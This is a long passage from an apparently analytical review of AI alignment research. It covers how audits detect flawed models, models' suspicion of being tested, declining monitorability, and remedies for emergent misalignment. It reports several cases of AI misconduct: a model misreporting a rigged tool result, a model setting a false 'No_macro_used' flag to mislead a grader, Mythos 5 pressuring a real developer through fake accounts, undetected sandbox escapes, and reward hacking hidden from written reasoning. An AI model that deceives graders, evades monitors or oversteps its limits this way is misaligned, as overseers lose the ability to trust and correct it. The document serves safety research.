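In the first case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The researchers examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian conversation, the user mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared in the explanations before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

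The explanations suggested that the model kept representing the user's native language as something other than English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This finding strongly corroborates the NLA's explanations, because they led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model. Retraining without the faulty pairs would further test whether they caused the switching.

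In the second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different number. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

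They checked this with an attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for 492, the result the tool returned. The graph is good evidence that the model calculated the answer in advance, but weaker evidence about intent, because a model could rely on its own calculation and still knowingly misreport the tool's result.

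The third case is the most worrying and has the least support. The developers told Mythos Preview to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of the script. According to the NLA explanations, the model was thinking about a grader and added the variable to mislead it.

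Anyone who reads the script can confirm that the model used a macro and that the variable is false. The motive is much harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support it with their experiment on another model, Opus 4.6, which a reward led to give even numbers when the user wanted odd ones. The experiment shows that a Claude model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but not why Mythos Preview wrote the variable.

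### From planted flaws to natural ones

The natural cases show that NLAs can be useful when nobody has planted a flaw. For example, the explanations led researchers to the cause of the language switching, which no invented paper had described. But the researchers already knew that the model was answering in the wrong language, and automated tests of the model's behaviour had found the problem with tool results. The NLA therefore helped to diagnose known problems, whereas a blind audit tests whether auditors can discover a problem without being told what it is.

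Diagnosing a known problem is valuable in itself. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had invested significantly in finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, including incidents in which models attacked real computer systems. But a tool that explains known problems well could still miss most unnoticed ones.

Planted flaws could be easier or harder to find in an audit than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow finetuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose flaws emerged more diffusely. But they also trained their models not to admit their flaws, which could make them harder to audit than a model with an unconcealed natural flaw, such as answering in the wrong language.

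Success rates on planted flaws are a poor guide to how many natural flaws an audit would find. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 planted behaviours. If the method used to train in a flaw makes that much difference, neither rate is likely to apply to a flaw that arose by accident. Researchers also can't calculate a success rate from natural flaws, because they don't know how many they have missed.

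A more realistic blind audit would plant flaws through broad training mixed with ordinary data. It would also include models with no planted flaw, and penalise auditors who claim to have found one in them.

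## What can be learned from a model that suspects a test or leaves its reasoning unwritten?

Tests and audits are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it does in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, makes this less likely, because the model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Developers can sometimes spot this awareness in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but the model may not write down its suspicion, or much else about how it reached a decision.

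### Why suspicion weakens a good result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 25% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 4% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 1% of the test cases and 24% of the real conversations.

Developers could set aside the cases in which the model was suspicious, but this might leave very little evidence. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent cases, developers can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below 0.3%. If it was unsuspecting in only 40 of them, developers can conclude from those 40, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 7%. The 40 cases may also be unrepresentative, since the model may have suspected nothing because they offered little temptation to misbehave.

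A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from a bad result less than the evidence from a good one. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

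Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real harm.

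### How often models suspect a test

The highest published figure is from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a low bar, since a model can consider a possibility without believing it. The figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model could in principle behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage this.

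Anthropic's own measure is stricter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes it using the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings from the model's internals connect its evaluation awareness to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

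cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap. A model that refuses a dangerous request only because it suspects a test is much more worrying than one that would have refused anyway.

The trend also depends on what researchers count. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports a similar increase for that model over Opus 4.7 and Mythos, although data from the auditing program Petri suggested the opposite. Mythos 5.1 stated such suspicions about as often as previous models. Counting only stated suspicions could miss many cases, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

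### When the reasoning is not written

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly have one language model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model has to write in order to think. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can complete before producing the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from there. A long plan would therefore normally leave a written trace, but a model that can do more within its layers needs to write less.

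AISI measured this ability with maths problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Deciding to cheat on a programming task probably takes less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, so a monitor can't count on finding that decision in what the model writes. But being able to solve maths problems without written working doesn't show that a model makes secret plans.

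AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep that content out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

OpenAI similarly found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That caution is reasonable because the tests measure what the model can do when asked.

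A model can leave things out of its reasoning without any special skill at concealment. Every model that AISI tested for cheating on tasks tried to cheat, and the models often left the cheating out of their reasoning and did not reliably admit it afterwards. Training can also remove the evidence, as Google found when it accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts.

If the reasoning reveals nothing, a monitor has to rely on actions. AISI tested such a monitor by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can access. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure for the newest model AISI tested, code-named Derwent, was 32%.

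The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% figure is more relevant for a model that aimed to escape, since such a model would have no reason to refuse. More reassuringly, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

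AISI had expected some decline. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

### Measuring unstated suspicion

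White-box methods might recover some of what a model leaves unwritten. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for unstated suspicion of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6.

One test checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it, and that Kyle is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

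The researchers turned such explanations into a rate in four steps:

1. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. The NLA wrote an explanation of the activation at each token.
3. A language model graded each explanation for evaluation awareness.
4. If the grader flagged any of the 50 explanations, the whole transcript counted as aware.

The grader was hard to design because many explanations describe the format of a task without suggesting that the model is being tested. For example, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness because GPQA is a benchmark, but a reference to an Indian chemistry exam format did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

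Even a 3% error rate could ruin the measure, because one flagged explanation is enough to flag a whole transcript. If each explanation had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, about 78% of ordinary transcripts would contain at least one. The method actually flagged only 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Even if both flags were random errors, the false alarm rate would be only about one per 1,200 explanations.

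| | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal coding transcripts flagged | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Tests with an NLA-measured rate above 5% | 10 of 16 |
| Of those ten, tests in which the model never stated suspicion | 7 |
| Tests with a stated rate above 5% | 1 of 16 (blackmail) |

The 16 tests covered both alignment and ordinary capabilities. Measured awareness was also low, though not zero, on user traffic, including conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts. The flagged conversations are a useful comparison because they can look a lot like alignment tests.

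Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test that scored 6%, just above the 5% line, would not be clearly different from ordinary coding. The pattern across ten tests is better evidence than any one result near that line.

The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA-measured rate was lower than the stated rate, partly because the model's responses ran to thousands of tokens and it stated its suspicion in only a small part of them. If 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response express suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. In a 500-token response, the chance is over 99%, so tests with short answers may appear to cause more suspicion than they do.

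Taking more samples wouldn't fully solve this, because the explanations did not mention a stated suspicion even at tokens right next to it. A transcript with no flags is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

### Checking the measure without knowing the belief

Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to raise or lower its belief that it was in a test, and checked whether the measure moved in the same direction. They did this by comparing tests with real traffic, steering the model, and rewriting the test prompts.

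The researchers built the steering vectors by taking the activations for a prompt that said the model was being tested and subtracting those for a matched prompt without that statement. They then added or subtracted the vectors at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the typical size of a middle-layer activation. On all six tests, adding the vectors raised the measured awareness and subtracting them lowered it.

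This is weaker evidence than it seems. As with a probe, steering changes the activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA's explanations should change whether or not the model's belief does. Better evidence comes from three alignment tests in which the unsteered model showed noticeable suspicion. As the researchers subtracted more of the vectors, the model also stated its suspicion less often, and the NLA does not affect what the model writes.

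Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem because it doesn't edit the activations. Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was. Measured awareness of being tested was the same or lower on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were within the noise.

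The realistic prompts also look less like exams, so the NLA's descriptions might have mentioned tests less often because there was less exam format to describe. This is less likely because the grader was supposed to ignore descriptions of format, but it remains possible. Together, the checks are reasonable evidence that the measure rises and falls with something like suspicion.

### Steering a model away from suspicion

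Anthropic also uses steering to estimate how a model would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested. Researchers run the usual safety tests while subtracting the vectors for evaluation awareness, then compare the results with the model's normal ones.

The Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but the effects on other tests were limited.

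*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports similar results for that model. Steering again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. But the limited effect on deception may not hold for every model. In a separate Anthropic assessment, suppressing these representations increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models.

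The straightforward interpretation is that real users would find the models somewhat easier to misuse than the tests suggest. Anthropic suggested another interpretation for Opus 4.6, which is that wondering whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. An artificial scenario and a real user's cover story can both contain an implausible excuse or a suspiciously convenient claim of authority. Steering that makes the model less alert to these clues might also make it cooperate more with real criminals. If so, the steered results would exaggerate the danger of the unsteered model in normal use.

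The vectors may also capture more than a belief about testing, because they contain every difference between the two prompts used to build them. Those differences could include general wariness or a more formal tone. Steering with the vectors also may not remove the belief. thezvi reports that, at least in some cases, steering reduced stated awareness in Opus 4.6 without much effect on unstated awareness. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later re-analysed transcripts from the same audit with NLAs, both kinds of awareness fell in the three tests with enough suspicion to measure.

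thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to test Anthropic's alternative explanation. One way would be to steer the model on real misuse attempts that it shows no sign of regarding as tests. If it still cooperates more, the steering must be affecting something other than a belief about testing. A comparison with random vectors would also help. Without such controls, the increase in misuse is a good reason for caution but a poor estimate of what the model does in real conversations.

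### What a reading can show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer NLAs to the much simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. A model answering that question can reread the whole conversation and connect clues it had not connected at the time, and it might lie. An NLA works from one activation at a time, and its training rewards a full description of that activation, so it may reveal a suspicion that the model would deny. But an NLA can also make things up, so neither method shows for certain what the model believed.

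The numbers are only useful for comparisons. A measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean the model thought there was a 20% chance of a test, or that it believed it was in a test 20% of the time. The rule that one flag in 50 tokens is enough was arbitrary, and a different rule would have given different rates. But a developer choosing between two versions of a test can reasonably prefer the one with the lower reading, as long as the responses are similar in length.

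*Evaluation Awareness* gives a white-box awareness rate of about 29% for Mythos Preview and suggests that the model's behaviour in the other 71% of audit scenarios is a more reliable signal. It may be, but the method probably missed suspicion in some of those scenarios, so it would be a mistake to treat every transcript without detected awareness as reliable.

Readings can also show that models don't always behave well when they suspect a test. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave an NLA to a Claude-based investigator and had it review transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the model seemed to think it was being tested, but never said so and behaved well. In others, it seemed to think the environment was fake and the testers had given it an opening to do something unauthorised, and it took the unauthorised action anyway. Because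 the transcripts were chosen from those already flagged, they can't show how common either pattern is.

Developers could test whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour by running the same scenario many times and comparing the runs in which the model shows signs of suspecting a test with the runs in which it doesn't. The model's good results deserve more trust if it behaves equally well in both groups, and much less if it behaves well only when it seems to suspect a test. The comparison would be imperfect because some runs would be in the wrong group.

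According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If the newer models also behave better in runs where they show no sign of suspecting a test, training is the more likely explanation.

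## Can bad behaviour be corrected once it is found?

Developers who find bad behaviour in a model can remove the training data behind it, change the model's activations while it runs, train the model further, or try to erase knowledge it should not have. Any of these can stop the behaviour in the developers' tests, but the model may still misbehave in situations the tests leave out. Some corrections mainly remove the signs that made the behaviour detectable.

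Much of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, it listed robbing a bank first. Researchers can produce this problem with little effort and they know its cause, so it is useful for comparing remedies. But it may be easier to fix than a flaw that developed over months of ordinary training.

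### Removing bad training data

The most direct remedy is to find the examples that taught the behaviour, delete them and train again. Anthropic traced the problem with the model that answered in the wrong language to faulty training pairs, which suggested this kind of fix.

A filter will miss some bad examples, so it matters how many a model can be trained on before it becomes misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure.

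A sparse autoencoder picked up the problem much earlier than the misalignment tests did. One of its features responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. It became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model can score zero on such tests and still misbehave when prompts resemble its training data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then asked for each answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure training examples. With 20% insecure code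 in the data, 22.3% of the answers in this format were misaligned. Models trained on just 5% insecure code also misbehaved in this format.

The cue can also be non-technical. The team trained another copy of GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. This copy gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

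A filter therefore has to be very thorough. As an invented example, suppose that 1,200 of 6,000 examples are bad, and that a filter removes 90% of those along with 1% of the good ones. That leaves 120 bad examples among 4,872, or about 2.5%, which is only half the share at which Dubiński and colleagues still found hidden misalignment.

Filtering also works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples during training. The equivalent of filtering in that case is to repair the tasks so that cheating no longer earns a reward.

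### Persona vectors

If retraining from scratch is too expensive, developers can change the activations instead. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it starts from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. Software uses the description to collect activations with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other:

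v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Developers can subtract a multiple of v from the activations whenever the finished model runs, which is ordinary steering. They can instead add v to the activations during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards, which is called preventative steering.

Supplying the unwanted trait with a vector during training can prevent the weights from acquiring it. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains flattery at level 5 and the model's normal level is 1. Without steering, training changes the weights until the model reaches 5. If the vector supplies the other 4, training leaves the weights unchanged, and the model returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies only 2, training changes the weights to supply the remaining 2, and the model ends up at 3 once the vector is removed. Real networks don't add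 up this neatly, but the principle is the same.

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else it changed in three open models. They fine-tuned each model on data that showed a trait, which raised its score for that trait to between 89% and 100%, and repeated the training with increasing amounts of steering. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs, and the answers stayed coherent. But even the strongest steering left much of the trait in place:

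| Model | Sycophancy score left | Hallucination score left | Success of harmful requests, without and with hallucination steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination also made the models much better at refusing harmful requests (last column), although it barely reduced hallucination in Llama. Tang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering partly counteracted this.

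Side effects can also be harmful. When the team steered Llama against sycophancy, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same benchmark, though safety improved slightly on a different benchmark. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the large ones show that a steady MMLU score doesn't guarantee that a steering method is safe.

Steering the models without fine-tuning them pushed the trait scores below 6%, but in one case it also reduced coherence to 40%. These results can't be fairly compared with those of preventative steering, because these models' trait scores were only 4% to 34% before steering.

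OpenAI's researchers instead steered their misaligned models by turning down the toxic persona feature. They reported that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal information.

OpenAI later found a more effective feature by looking for those that bad training had weakened. This feature, described in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's answer. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent. Bad training had apparently suppressed the model's usual helpful character as well as strengthening a malicious one, so a developer who looks only for strengthened features could miss the better remedy.

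Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, intervened more forcefully by removing a small group of persona directions from one model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. That is harmless if the data is bad advice, but it would be a problem in normal fine-tuning, where developers want the model to learn from the data.

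### Retraining on good examples

Further training changes the weights, so nobody has to keep steering the model afterwards. It can also reduce bad behaviour more than steering does. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), the best steering vector reduced a small model's misalignment score to 50.4, while fine-tuning on harmless examples reduced it to 40.8. Neither method removed the harmful behaviour completely.

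Wang and colleagues had much more success with GPT-4o. They first misaligned the model by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

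The model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain reverse the bad training, while examples from another domain mainly stop its effects from spreading. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not returned to normal levels after 180 training steps.

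Dubiński and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution. They also trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained code-like cues.

These results are compatible. Ordinary chat contains few prompts that resemble the insecure examples, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to them. Training on secure code might have removed the problem on those prompts too, but Wang and colleagues' main test covered subjects such as health, money and politics, so it couldn't detect this. A developer who knows what caused a problem should include similar prompts in both the retraining data and the tests.

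### Misalignment that starts with cheating

Developers wouldn't deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code, but they do accidentally reward cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments. The model learned to cheat on many of the tasks. It also started to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned.

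The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using rewards based on human preferences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the retrained model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when working as a coding agent.

Anthropic later examined the same model with the Jacobian lens. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers. These words were almost absent in a clean version of the model, and safety training had only partly reduced them. The safety training had not used the lens, so this is independent evidence that the repair was incomplete.

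The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was inoculation prompting, in which developers use the training prompt to tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but its other behaviour is much better than it would be without that prompt. This probably works for a similar reason to preventative steering. If the prompt already gives a reason for cheating, training is less likely to turn the model into the sort of character that cheats without permission.

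*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced this result with Llama 3.3 70B. The model was given 103 coding problems whose tests contained errors and could be passed by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat without the special prompt became broadly misaligned, while those that learned with it cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Repairing the tests prevented both the cheating and the misalignment, but developers can only repair loopholes they know about.

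Other results on inoculation prompting are less encouraging. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with an inoculation prompt behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when given a similar instruction, even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included written reasoning. Both conditions are closer to how Anthropic has used the method in production, so the risk there may be smaller.

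Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance, to protect the model during later training that the developer might not control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find and fix loopholes. The model apparently came to believe this, since it defended the view in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never read the documents. The documents had made the problem worse, even though the model's answers about its beliefs would have suggested that they had worked.

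### Training a model to reflect

The July 2026 global workspace paper describes a remedy based on what a model would say if someone interrupted it. Since a model's unwritten reasoning partly uses representations of words it might say, the researchers expected that changing what it was disposed to say about a situation would also change how it reasoned there. Their method, counterfactual reflection training, has four steps:

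1. Start Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 tasks and stop each one at a random point. In some cases, the model has already done something wrong.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Show the model 20 of Anthropic's written principles for Claude and have it write a reflection that applies the relevant ones to the task.
4. Remove the principles from the prompt and train the model to write the reflection without them. The training covers only the reflection, not the actions that came before it.

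The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In 27 long transcripts, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a bug and created one itself. On a scale from 0 (a full admission) to 1 (presenting the invented bug as real), the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

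After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens while the model read the test prompts. The team removed the corresponding directions to see whether they mattered:

| | Original model | Original, directions removed | Trained model | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

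In the first test, removing the directions reversed most of the improvement and did not affect the original model, which is good evidence that the training worked through those directions. In the second test, removing them also made the original model worse. The trained model was still 0.25 better than the original, down from 0.33, so about three quarters of its advantage must have come from something other than the directions.

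The method is attractive because developers need examples only of the right reasons, not of the right action. But the training is designed to change what the lens reads, so seeing "honest" in the lens is weaker evidence that the model is honest than it would be without the training.

### Erasing dangerous knowledge

Developers may also want to remove some of what a model knows, such as how to make weapons. Unlearning is training meant to erase particular knowledge and leave the rest intact. If it worked perfectly, a jailbreak could not extract the knowledge because the model would no longer have it.

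Several researchers suspect that many methods for making a model forget information only hide it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes that existing methods create an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model stops giving sensitive answers but its activations still contain the information.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4% in a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. But the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The model had mostly learned to refuse, so someone who had already narrowed a problem down to a few options could still use it to choose the right one. In another model, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell substantially, but so did general knowledge.

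*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable view of two well-known unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. It classes knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and as erased otherwise. By this standard, both methods erase knowledge. A detector that reads knowledge from the model's internals also found no more sign of the erased facts than of facts the model had never known. According to the paper, however, light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge.

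Whether that matters depends on who has the weights. People who can only send prompts to a company's model can't retrain it, so erasure in this weaker sense may be enough. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which unlearned knowledge returned after later training. It argues that existing methods change weights the model also needs for its general abilities, and proposes moving the hazardous knowledge into a separate part of the model. Some models consist partly of "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. If the hazardous knowledge were all in a few experts, a developer could delete them before releasing the model.

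### When a correction spoils detection

A correction can also remove the evidence of bad behaviour without removing the behaviour. The clearest case is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results, which have three different denominators:

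| Measure | Change during training | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% | Their own starting frequency |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% | Their own starting level |
| Shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | All shortcuts |

The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative fall of about 28%, so the 61% is not a measure of that fall. The terms may have declined more steeply because the model also used fewer or vaguer words to discuss the shortcuts it still mentioned.

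The third measure is a share, so it doesn't show how many unmentioned shortcuts there were. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the second measure, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them unmentioned, there would be 1,260 at the end, 459 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801. This is an estimate, because features that suggest a shortcut are not the same as confirmed shortcuts.

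A monitor that searched the reasoning for hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement even though the cheating seemed to increase. Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first.

### Should developers train against a probe?

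Developers could make the same mistake with a model's activations. If a probe detects deception, they could add its output to the training loss:

loss = task loss + β · sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w and b are the probe's parameters, and β sets the size of the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model honest, by moving the representation of deception out of the direction w, or by producing a kind of deception that the probe was not built to recognise. The formula rewards all three equally. The title of *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises the objection.

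Nadaf's experiments show that clearing a signal from a model can leave the behaviour in place. After fine-tuning had misaligned the model, three different edits to its weights failed to remove the tendency. In the clearest case, about 97% of the direction that carried the misalignment re-formed inside the part of the model that the edit had cleared. Nadaf edited the weights and did not train against a probe, but the result is still a reason not to treat a direction and a behaviour as the same thing.

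The best argument for training on a probe is that there may be no other signal. If no human can check a model's answer, rewards based on the answer will favour whatever sounds convincing, so an imperfect internal measure of honesty might be better than none. Preventative steering and Nadaf's removal of persona directions during fine-tuning also show that using internal directions in training can prevent misbehaviour, although neither method rewards the model for a low probe score.

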